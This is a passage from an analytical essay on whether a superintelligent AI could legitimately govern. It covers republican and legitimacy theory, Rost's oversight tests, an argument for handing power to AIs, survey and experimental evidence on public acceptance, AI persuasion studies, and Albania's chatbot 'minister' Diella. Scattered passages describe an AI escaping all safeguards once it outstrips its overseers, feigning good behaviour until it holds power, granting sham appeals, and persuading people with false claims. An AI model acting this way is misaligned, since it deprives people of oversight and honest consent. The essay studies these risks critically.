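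Much depends on whether step 1 describes freedom correctly. Imagine two towns, each with an open ward. In one, the council could overrule an order to close the ward. In the other, the ward is open only because the AI permits it. Residents of both towns can do the same things today, so they are equally free on the *negative* view of liberty, which requires only that nobody actually stops you. Sparrow thinks the residents of the second town are not free at all.

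He supports this by describing how dependent people behave. They try to guess what the powerful want, flatter them, and struggle to make plans. He says many women and many employees will recognise this. Pettit's *eyeball test* is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Sparrow thinks nobody could do that with a superintelligent AI.

A perfect AI would make this evidence less relevant, because residents would have nothing to fear from it and no reason to flatter it, though those who doubted its goodwill might still be afraid. The remaining objection is about status: a person's rights should not depend on someone else's goodwill, even if that goodwill is completely reliable. Some people find this obvious, while others don't see the harm in such dependence. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets,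 so he treats domination as very bad but accepts that something could outweigh it.

### Limits, recall and exit

An AI might avoid dominating people if it were built so that it could never want to act against their interests. Sparrow answers that people would still be at its mercy if it could harm them should it want to. He admits that an AI whose design made such a wish impossible would push republican ideas about liberty to their limits, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence. He also questions whether a machine with fixed desires would be an agent, and warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own, as happened with Williamson's humanoids.

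If the AI were not an agent, it might be more like a dam, which can destroy a town without dominating it. But the engineer who controls the dam's gates may well dominate the people downstream. Similarly, fixed limits on the AI could transfer the domination to whoever wrote them. The residents would no longer be subject to the AI's arbitrary power, but they would live permanently under its designers' choices.

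An AI could instead serve as an executive. People would decide what they wanted, and the AI would find the best way to achieve it. Sparrow agrees that AI can often be used like this. But if the AI could ignore their decisions, people would again depend on its goodwill.

Recall does better by Sparrow's own standard, because he says that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it and ultimately overthrow it. An AI that people could dismiss without its help or permission would pass this part of the test. But a national vote might still leave the town unprotected, because the residents could lose every recall election for fifty years if most of the country was happy with the AI. Pettit wants every part of society to be able to challenge what the state does, so the residents would also need something like a court that could reopen the ward.

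Being able to leave can also protect people. An employee who can easily find another job has less to fear from her boss, and the war's opponents could leave Banks's Culture. But the residents would lose the hospital if they left, and many would also leave parents or jobs behind. Being able to leave also gives little protection if the AI controls the border, because people then need its permission to go.

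### Decisions that nobody can follow

The opacity that worries Danaher would be a problem even if the AI were not powerful enough to defeat us. He thinks a government's legitimacy depends on both its results and its procedures. If only results mattered, he argues, a court could justify treating a witness cruelly to reach a more accurate verdict. If only procedures mattered, a respectful and inclusive process would be legitimate even if it clearly led to a terrible decision. The AI's excellent results therefore count in its favour, but Danaher also requires that people can understand and take part in the decisions that bind them.

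The residents might receive an explanation involving four thousand factors, which none of them could follow, or a simple one that left out most of the reasons for the decision. Either way, they could do little to argue with the decision. It would not help much if the AI's programmers understood it, because the programmers would then be ruling the residents, and Estlund's objection would apply again.

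Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle their algorithms, since they would lose benefits such as more efficient electricity grids. He considers several ways of keeping people involved, from human review of decisions to merging humans with machines. He doubts that any one of them would be enough, though a combination might be.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes the role Danaher gives to opacity, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. For example, a health minister who hid her reasons for closing the ward might keep the residents from using their right to appeal. The paper then argues that algorithmic rulers don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so one can't simply judge them by the standards for human governments.

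The right to rule normally comes with obligations to the people ruled, so if the AI can't owe the residents an explanation, it is hard to see why they would have a duty to obey it. The people who put the AI in charge would still have obligations, and the residents could reasonably ask them why they had handed the ward to something that doesn't have to answer for its decisions.

### Rost's six tests

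Rost asks whether a much more modest arrangement could work. A superintelligent AI would have authority over one limited area, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Human governments would keep all their other powers, could suspend or abolish the AI's role, and would have to renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job. He applies six tests and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any of them.

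| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for the AI's decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Does the AI have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct the AI or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though he calls this contested |
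| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Resilience | Would the rest of government keep working if it failed? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however people built the AI and would get worse as the AI's advantage grew. Subsidiarity fails because a very successful AI tends to acquire more work. Legislatures would respond to its success by giving it new areas of responsibility, and in a crisis it might act first and receive permission afterwards. Its existing areas would also have vague boundaries. An AI responsible only for safe births would have an interest in ambulances, and then in the roads they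 use. An independent court could police these boundaries. For resilience, Rost suggests several AI systems that check one another.

The European Union shows how weak formal limits can be. National parliaments can object that a proposed law deals with something the member states should decide for themselves, but they cannot force the European Commission to withdraw it. When twelve parliaments objected to a proposal in 2012, the Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked political support, not because it accepted the objection.

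Rost's most original point is that several safeguards could fail together. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question and replace its governor, so a weakness in one safeguard needn't weaken the others. An AI far more capable than its overseers could escape all the safeguards at once, because they all depend on the overseers being able to evaluate what the AI does.

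Rost concludes that theories of government have always presupposed *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. This premise is partly right but too strong. He separates reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. Better tools could solve the first problem, so only the second is structural. Rost expects the second to be the normal case because he thinks the AI's advantage would come from mental operations that people can't perform.

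It might instead come from reading every birth record in the country without getting tired. No person could do that, but an ordinary doctor could understand the conclusion that certain complications are more dangerous in small wards, and could check a sample of the records. Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. (There are exceptions, such as a forecast of how the closure will affect the town in thirty years.)

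Raz would let people judge the AI by its track record instead. Rost objects that the AI would understand the measures of success better than its overseers do, and could influence those measures. This problem is serious but limited. If the AI counted only survival rates, mothers who gave birth in a car on the way to the new hospital could still report it, and they would not need superhuman intelligence to know that something had gone wrong.

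People governed by an AI need to be able to notice when it governs them badly and do something about it, which probably doesn't require minds like its own. Other AI systems could help them notice, and Rost grants that weaker supervisors can already partly oversee stronger models. But people would then have to trust the AIs helping them. Oversight could still fail if the gap in ability between the ruling AI and its overseers were wide enough, though Rost hasn't shown that every AI wiser than our officials would create such a gap.

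He considers the objection that his tests come from democratic theory and were bound to reject such an AI. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely satisfy the test of accountability. So the tests don't reject everything, but someone who judges governments only by their results could still refuse to use them.

### The case for handing over power

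*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided that they keep examining their moral views and change them for good reasons. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, wrote the essay as a personal guest post for Forethought's newsletter. It opens with Calvin's reply to Byerley that the Machines' control might be wonderful, a view the blogger shares.

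Bentham's Bulldog expects future AIs to be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to manage a period of very rapid technological change. Another premise is that nearly every past society committed serious wrongs it considered normal, so it would be surprising if ours did not. An AI adviser might identify these wrongs, but people often ignore moral advice that would require them to give something up. For example, many people who decide that eating meat is wrong continue to eat it.

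Bentham's Bulldog rejects a permanent human veto for the same reason, arguing that letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. The comparison works for questions such as how to make births safer, where the goal is agreed, as it is in chess. But the residents and the AI may disagree about how much a town's way of life is worth.

The essay proposes handing over power only after the AIs have met several conditions. They would have to show that they had no hidden aims, that they were good at philosophy and open to changing their minds, and that their preferences were stable, which Bentham's Bulldog says is not true of current systems. They would also need an immense intellectual advantage over people and a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company.

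Bentham's Bulldog offers several answers to the worry about disenfranchising people. In a representative democracy, most of us already leave decisions to others, and taking part may be valuable only for its results. Future AIs might also be conscious and vastly outnumber humans, so denying them political rights could disenfranchise far more minds than granting them would. Finally, humans and AIs could make a deal in which humans kept control of the solar system and AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe.

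That deal weakens the essay as a defence of centralised AI government. Most of the value that Bentham's Bulldog hopes to gain lies in distant galaxies, and the deal would let people keep the decisions close to home, so the residents could keep their maternity ward. The argument about moral error still applies on Earth, but there it has to be weighed against people's interest in governing themselves, and trillions of future minds are no longer at stake.

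Critics also doubt that anyone could verify the AIs' moral wisdom. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and designing tests of philosophical ability. But philosophers disagree about many of the answers. They could judge whether an AI argued well without knowing whether its conclusion was true. If the conclusion was shocking, the public might be unable to tell whether it was a moral discovery or a well-argued mistake.

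Someone able to rewrite the AIs could also let them behave well until the AIs held power, then change their aims. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project to build the AIs, or a rule that leading AIs from different companies must agree on a plan while investigators look for collusion. These precautions would help, but somebody would have to maintain them after the AIs took over. Bentham's Bulldog also wants a legal procedure for taking power back if the handover happens early. Sparrow would presumably reply that the procedure protects people only if the AIs can't ignore it.

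The essay's best reply is that human rule can be hard to reverse too. People have kept harmful institutions going for centuries, and the alternative to an AI is never a perfect democracy. In a dictatorship, the residents already can't contest the closure of their ward. The republican objection gives them little reason to prefer the dictator to a kind and competent AI, except that he will eventually die and they may be able to overthrow him sooner. People in a working democracy would give up much more under an AI ruler.

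### Rightful rule and accepted rule

Even if a philosopher proved that the AI had the right to close the ward, the residents might still protest. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. By *legitimacy* he means perceived legitimacy. His main example is social media, which gave people easier ways to speak and much larger audiences, but the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having this power in the first place.

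Abiri recommends having institutions that people already consider authoritative make the rules for AI, explaining decisions in familiar forms, and giving people an impartial way to challenge those decisions. Abiri's earlier *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that citizens help write a constitution for the AI models used in their country, and that developers use it in training. The residents might then be familiar with the principles behind the closure and have had a share in writing them, but they might still not know how the AI had applied those principles to their ward.

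Most of these measures could win acceptance without making the AI's rule rightful. The residents might object less if the decision came in a letter from the old health board after a public meeting, but this would not satisfy Sparrow if the AI could have ignored the meeting. Residents might also object to an AI whose rule was rightful. Many could still hate taking orders from a machine even if it served them better by their own standards, explained itself clearly and obeyed a court that could overrule it.

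A right of appeal could both win acceptance for an AI ruler and prevent domination. It has to look fair to the people who use it if it is to win acceptance, but to prevent domination, people must be able to use it to overrule the AI on something the AI considers important. An AI that cared only about acceptance could let people win one appeal in ten, always on matters where it didn't mind losing, and residents might still think they had had a fair hearing.

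## What people say and do when asked to accept AI decisions

In 1965 the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support for a government. *Specific support* comes from satisfaction with particular results, such as a tax cut or shorter hospital waits, and fades when the results get worse. *Diffuse support* is attachment to the institutions themselves, and it survives bad results. A shopkeeper with diffuse support may hate a new business tax and vote against the party that introduced it, but she pays it because she thinks parliament is entitled to set taxes.

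The acceptance condition requires diffuse support, because every government has to disappoint some people. An AI that presided over ten prosperous years might be very popular without having any diffuse support, and nobody would know until the first recession.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that few people have dealt directly with AI in public services. This makes acceptance hard to study. Researchers have mostly had to ask people how they would feel about an imaginary arrangement, then look for hints of how they would react if its decisions went against them.

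### What the surveys asked

One of the most quoted results comes from IE University in Spain, which polled 2,500 European adults in January 2019. It found that 25 per cent were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Its announcement, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), and the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) both presented this as a preference for AI over politicians. But someone can be somewhat in favour of letting an AI make a few important decisions and still want politicians to make the rest.

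In 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries a different question. NBC Washington reported that it asked them about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving the freed seats to an AI with access to people's data. In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour. The university's headline was *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, but the proposal would give an AI only some of the seats, so it could still lose every vote.

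Opinion varied widely between countries. About 75 per cent of Chinese respondents liked the idea, while 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports majorities against it of 69 per cent in the UK, 56 per cent in the Netherlands and 54 per cent in Germany. If the sample was split evenly between countries, each had about 250 respondents, so even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. German opinion could therefore easily be evenly split, although the British majority is clear. The apparent rise in support from 25 to 51 per cent in two years isn't evidence of a trend, because the questions were so different.

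The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, has asked a more consistent question. Its Global Dialogues, online surveys of about a thousand people each, ask whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that about 37 per cent agreed in 2025, while *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38 per cent. In the ninth round, in 2026, 36.6 per cent of 1,103 participants in 69 countries agreed. The project noticed a slight rise from round to round in 2025, but a change of one or two points means little in samples of this size.

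### The 58 per cent figure

Another of the project's results has attracted more attention. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) repeats the claim. The wording sounds as if each participant compared the two and 58 per cent chose the chatbot.

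Other accounts suggest that 58 per cent may simply be the share who trust chatbots. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives the figure in describing the fourth round, alongside the claim that "thirty percent more people" trust their chatbot than their representative. That would fit a survey that asked about chatbots and representatives separately. The index also puts the share who trust chatbots at a similar 55 per cent. In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the project repeats that people trust chatbots more than representatives, but the evidence it gives is the question about better decisions, to which well under half said yes.

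The 58 per cent figure is probably the share who trust chatbots, though the project's own wording in the index gives it a different meaning. The two readings can produce very different figures. If 58 per cent trust chatbots and 28 per cent trust representatives, the share who trust a chatbot but not their representative could be anything from 30 to 58 per cent, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

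The project asked people about their trust in chatbots "to act in their best interests". Respondents presumably thought of a program that helps them write letters and has no power to tax or arrest them. Far fewer, about 34 per cent, trusted the companies behind the chatbots, though that question was worded slightly differently. People would find it much harder to ignore an AI's makers if it ran the country.

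### Why "better than my politicians" is not consent

A patient may think her pharmacist would make better decisions about the hospital's budget than its present managers do, without agreeing to put the pharmacist in charge. She might prefer to have better managers. Her opinion also depends on who the managers are, and it might change quickly if they improved or if the pharmacist made one expensive mistake.

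The 36.6 per cent who think AI could decide better than their representatives were comparing real politicians with an imaginary AI. The question did not specify what powers the AI would have or whether anyone could remove it, and it did not mention a decision that would leave the participant worse off. A corruption scandal could also raise the figure without improving anyone's opinion of AI.

Other answers from the ninth round suggest that most people would prefer not to hand over power. When the project asked participants how they would most like their community to handle its decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding on their behalf, and 8.4 per cent chose a human doing so. Almost half, 49.7 per cent, chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 36.6 per cent, because participants were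 choosing their favourite of several options and thinking about community matters, not national ones. Some of those who preferred another option might still have tolerated an AI deciding for them.

The project also asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. For these people, meeting the capability condition would not be enough to meet the acceptance condition. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

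People were more relaxed about AI handling routine matters. A third would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than have a longer meeting in person. More participants wanted help from an AI than from a human with local services, local spending, everyday administration and rules for online content. Although 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say now was that their view wouldn't change anything, few of them wanted to give up their say.

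These answers all come from people with reliable internet access who take surveys through the recruitment site Prolific, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. The project warns that the ninth round was not a nationally representative poll, although its 2025 index describes its participants as a globally representative sample. Older people who rarely use AI might well be less enthusiastic. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* cautions that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when.

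### The same budget from a machine

In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) used an experiment to separate what people think of a decision from what they think of whoever made it. In April 2019, they showed 572 members of a German online panel the same pie chart of the European Union's annual budget. Each participant read one of three accounts of how the budget had been decided.

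In one account, politicians drafted, debated and passed the budget, as they do now. In another, an AI calculated the best division of the money, and politicians then debated its proposal and changed it if necessary. In the last, the AI's budget went to the Court of Auditors for checking and then to the President of the European Commission and the budget commissioner for signature. Participants rated each process and its result.

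| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Politicians alone | AI drafts, politicians decide | AI decides | Effect size (r), politicians alone against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens could take part | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 | 0.25 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| The budget would achieve its goals | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 | 0.11 |
| Acceptance of the decision | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 | 0.15 |

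The effect size *r* runs from 0, for no difference, to 1. Conventionally, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, so these differences are modest. But people had less confidence in an identical budget when an AI had decided it. Starke and Lünich had expected the AI to be rated higher than politicians on the last two rows, because they thought people would credit it with better results. An AI that governed better might therefore get less credit for it than a human government would.

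When politicians kept the final say, the AI's involvement made a significant difference only to the first row. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) found a similar pattern in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies. People tend to be more favourable when AI adds to what humans can do, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten their rights.

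This is encouraging for governments that want AI advice. But participants couldn't tell whether the debate ever changed anything, so they might have accepted the AI's budget just as readily if politicians always passed it unchanged.

The AI in the last account didn't act entirely alone either. Two officials had to sign its budget, and participants still gave politicians a noticeable role in it. Acceptance might have been lower if nobody had the power to refuse. The panel was also better educated than the German public, and the experiment took place more than three years before ChatGPT. People who now use AI every day might answer differently.

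### More trust, less control

The more recent experiment by Wuttke and colleagues gives a better idea of what people might like and dislike about AI in government. They showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of three public tasks: processing taxes, approving welfare benefits, and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. For each task, each participant read about human officials, an AI that did the routine work with clear benefits, or the same AI with an added paragraph on one of its risks.

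Participants then rated four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Two were about trust (for instance, that the government makes "quick and good decisions") and two were about loss of control (for instance, that anonymous forces make the decisions that affect their lives).

Descriptions of the beneficial AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 (0.36 standard deviations). They also increased people's feeling of having lost control of the government by 0.36 points (0.25 standard deviations). An AI could therefore win specific support through efficient service while weakening the sense of control that diffuse support may depend on.

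The paragraphs about risks had much larger effects. Each covered one risk: the state could lose the human expertise to manage without AI, people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody could properly see how it reached them. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 with human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43, an effect of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Trust fell below its level under human officials, even though these participants had also read about the benefits. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of them wanted the state to use less AI.

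Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for a process that begins when a government introduces AI, services improve, and people approve. Officials then use it more widely until the public notices that they can't easily question the system or do without it, and support collapses. The experiment shows how people respond when somebody points out the risks, as opposition parties and journalists presumably would. It doesn't show the whole process happening, because each participant read a text and answered at once.

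The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the AI, because participants who read about human officials saw a description of current practice that didn't mention backlogs, prejudice or unanswered letters. Reading about those problems might also have made people feel powerless. A fairer test would describe the worst features of both systems.

Wuttke and colleagues measured whether people felt less in control, not whether they would refuse to comply. Many people feel that they have no control over their bank or electricity supplier but pay the bills anyway. Whether people who felt this way about an AI would resist it probably depends on what the AI required them to do.

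### People who lose

Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the losing side's willingness to accept an outcome as legitimate. It is a harder test than average approval because winners have an easy reason to be satisfied. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed so that every participant lost.

In one study, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones. However they voted, participants were told on screen that the majority had voted the other way.

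Fulay and colleagues compared four groups of 42 to 48 people to estimate the effect of two treatments, separately and combined. One group had given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. Another saw a chart of other people's predicted positions and could listen to recordings of those people explaining the experiences behind their views. The third group did both, and the fourth did neither.

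For people who hadn't given an interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. If trust follows a bell curve, the first effect would raise an average person's trust above that of about three-quarters of those who saw no chart. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so that effect might be very small. Participants' views on the proposals didn't measurably change. They seem to have become somewhat more willing to abide by a decision they still disagreed with, which is close to what diffuse support requires.

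The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but weakened the chart's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who were interviewed felt more invested and so reacted more strongly when the decision went against them. If that is right, an AI ruler that consulted everyone at length and then overruled them might sometimes earn less trust than one that only explained itself. One interviewed participant said that if a proposal passed, the organisers must have listened, and if it failed, she wouldn't feel heard.

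These results are weak evidence about whether people would obey an AI. The screen presented each outcome as a majority vote, which people may already have reasons to accept. In follow-up conversations, participants were happy for AI to collect and summarise opinions but did not want it to make the final decision, especially on important matters. The outcomes also had no consequences for participants, so they could easily say they would abide by a $30 minimum wage because they would not have to pay it.

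To make every participant lose, the researchers selected profiles for the chart so that most of the people on it appeared to disagree with that participant. This majority was not real, yet seeing it explained increased trust. The selection was reasonable in an experiment, but a government could do the same. People's willingness to accept a loss is some evidence of whether they think the process was fair, but they can be wrong about that.

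The players who voted for an AI's rule in the Democratic AI experiment at least had money at stake and could choose a different rule. But they had all agreed to play, and they could stop caring about the result when the game ended. These studies tested how people respond to small real losses or large hypothetical ones. None followed people who lost a home, a benefit or a court case because of an AI's decision and asked whether they still thought the AI should have the power to decide.

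### When the ruler can persuade

A real AI might be able to get people to comply willingly through conversation, without the surgery that Williamson's humanoids used. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000 on top of payments for each conversation.

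The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.9 more than professional fundraisers and 8.2 more than members of the public. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

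The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters'. Under those limits, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People also couldn't tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

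If an AI government announced an unpopular pension reform, then discussed it privately with every pensioner, and opposition fell, would that mean the pensioners had accepted the reform?

People who accept AI decisions because an AI persuaded them may still have consented. Human governments also try to persuade people, and changing your mind after hearing good arguments is a sound way to consent. Some of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more accurate than the human persuaders. A pensioner who learns that the pension fund will run out in eight years, and can check that this is true, is better able to decide.

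But the experiment gives little reason to assume that this kind of persuasion depends on good reasons. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones and people can't tell them apart, an AI could win support for the reform whether or not the fund was running out. Its approval rating afterwards would show that it was persuasive, but would be much weaker evidence that the reform was sensible or that people would have accepted it after hearing the other side.

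In a democracy the opposition could use an equally capable AI to reply. That would make it harder for one side to win just by producing more claims, though it might not help everyone find the truth. But an AI that governed alone might control the models its critics used. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about companies, which could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

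The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that persuasion could secure diffuse support. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either. One conversation could perhaps help a government win a difficult referendum, but it wouldn't keep people loyal for a generation.

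A ruling AI could talk to people every day rather than just once, and nobody knows whether the effects would build up or people would stop listening. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger about public policy. They might have been harder to persuade about a cut to their own pensions, or about whether the AI should be in power at all, neither of which Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

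Acceptance would be more convincing if people still gave it after hearing the best case against the AI. They could hear the government's AI and then an independent one, with equal time for each and a record of which claims were false, and give their answer some months later. It matters whether they could have heard something that changed their minds, and whether changing their minds would have had any effect.

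### What evidence over time would have to show

Most research can't distinguish specific from diffuse support because it records people's opinions only once. In the review by Biały and colleagues, nearly 60 per cent of the studies relied on surveys and another 12 per cent on experiments within surveys. The Global Dialogues repeat some questions, but similar percentages in two rounds don't show whether individuals kept the same opinion. To distinguish the two kinds of support, researchers would need to follow the same people through good and bad decisions.

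Suppose a country chose twenty towns by lot and let an AI decide housing-benefit claims there, while human officials continued to decide them in twenty others. Researchers could interview claimants before the change and every year for five years afterwards. The people whose claims failed would be the most informative. Suppose the share of them who thought the office had a right to decide fell from 60 to 50 per cent in the towns with human officials, but from 60 to 35 per cent in the towns with the AI. The extra fall of 15 percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of how much the AI reduced acceptance.

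People's behaviour would matter as much as their stated opinions. Researchers could count appeals, see whether claimants became less honest about their incomes, and check whether they moved to a town with human officials. They would have to keep track of those who moved, since surveying only the people who stayed could make the AI look more popular than it was. They would also want to measure support after a serious public mistake. If it recovered once the office had corrected the error and compensated people, it would look more like diffuse support than if it depended on the public never learning of a mistake by the AI.

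The trial could also test persuasion by having the AI explain refusals to claimants in some of its towns and humans explain them in others. At the end, residents could vote on whether to keep the AI. A vote to keep it would show that it was popular, but the reaction of those who voted against it would be better evidence of losers' consent.

Even a successful trial under parliamentary control could not show whether claimants would still comply if the AI replaced parliament. They would know that an elected government had set up the AI and could switch it off, so they might comply out of loyalty to that government.

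## Albania's AI minister and the Emirates' AI agents

No government has run a trial like that, but two have made unusually large claims about the AI they use. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and promised that it would take over public tenders, but its job is clerical. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years.

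### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people find and obtain official documents on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* repeats the government's figures of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal by September 2025. One person asking five questions might count as five interactions, so it is hard to tell how many people used Diella.

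Politicians had promoted AI colleagues before Rama did. Alisa, the chatbot that supposedly challenged Putin in 2018, was a publicity exercise. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, found no indication that its promoter had even tried to register it as a candidate. In 2023 Romania's government introduced Ion, an "AI councillor" that was supposed to summarise what citizens wanted. Its live conversation with the prime minister turned out to be staged, and its website stopped responding in early 2025. Kayser-Bril considers Diella different because Rama wanted to put it in charge of contracts, which involve a lot of money.

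Two presidential decrees of September 2025 appointed Rama prime minister and named his cabinet. They also made him responsible for setting up Diella and keeping it working. Diella got no building, staff or budget. According to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

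When Rama presented the new cabinet to parliament, opposition members banged their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The government had recorded a video in which Diella's avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, said that it had no personal ambitions and that being called unconstitutional had hurt it. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave Diella the floor himself because, he said, the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. Diella could therefore address parliament only during Rama's speaking time.

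### What Albania has built

In a public tender, firms bid for a state contract, such as building a road, and officials choose the winner. A corrupt official can write the requirements to suit a friend's firm, tell the friend what rivals have offered, or score the friend's bid generously. Rama favours using AI because, he argues, technology has no friends and no fear of reprisals. He described Albania to *The New York Times* as a country of cousins, where perfectly fair dealings are difficult. He has also promised to take Albania into the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants less corruption first.

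In September 2025 Rama promised that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them entirely free of corruption, according to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*. Firstpost adds that the ministries would hand over the work step by step, and that the government had not disclosed how far people would supervise Diella. One reason to be sceptical about the timetable was that Rama had also announced a ban on TikTok, which Albanians could still easily use, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*.

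A year later, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that the people responsible had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Rama is more positive, but he also describes a system that has not yet been built. In Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, he denies that Diella is inactive and says that Albanian experts have written 450 pages of specifications, that the World Bank has not objected to them, and that the government is ready to start building.

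Rama also says that a central purchasing body now handles tenders and that ministers have no part in them. If so, a minister would find it harder to steer a contract to a relative. But this change didn't need AI, and if corruption falls, it will be harder to tell how much Diella contributed and how much the purchasing body did. As evidence of progress, Rama says that more companies now win contracts relative to the number of tenders. That may well mean the system is more open, but three firms with the same owner would also count as three winners.

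Use of Diella as an assistant has meanwhile grown. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a later video in which the avatar claims more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents since it began, and about 20,000 interactions a day now. Users of the newest version can explain what they need in ordinary language, and it finds the right service and helps them through the steps. These figures also come from the government, and they concern people who want documents rather than firms bidding for contracts.

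Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. The usage figures give some support to the claim about access, but the claim about accountability depends mainly on a procurement system that doesn't exist yet.

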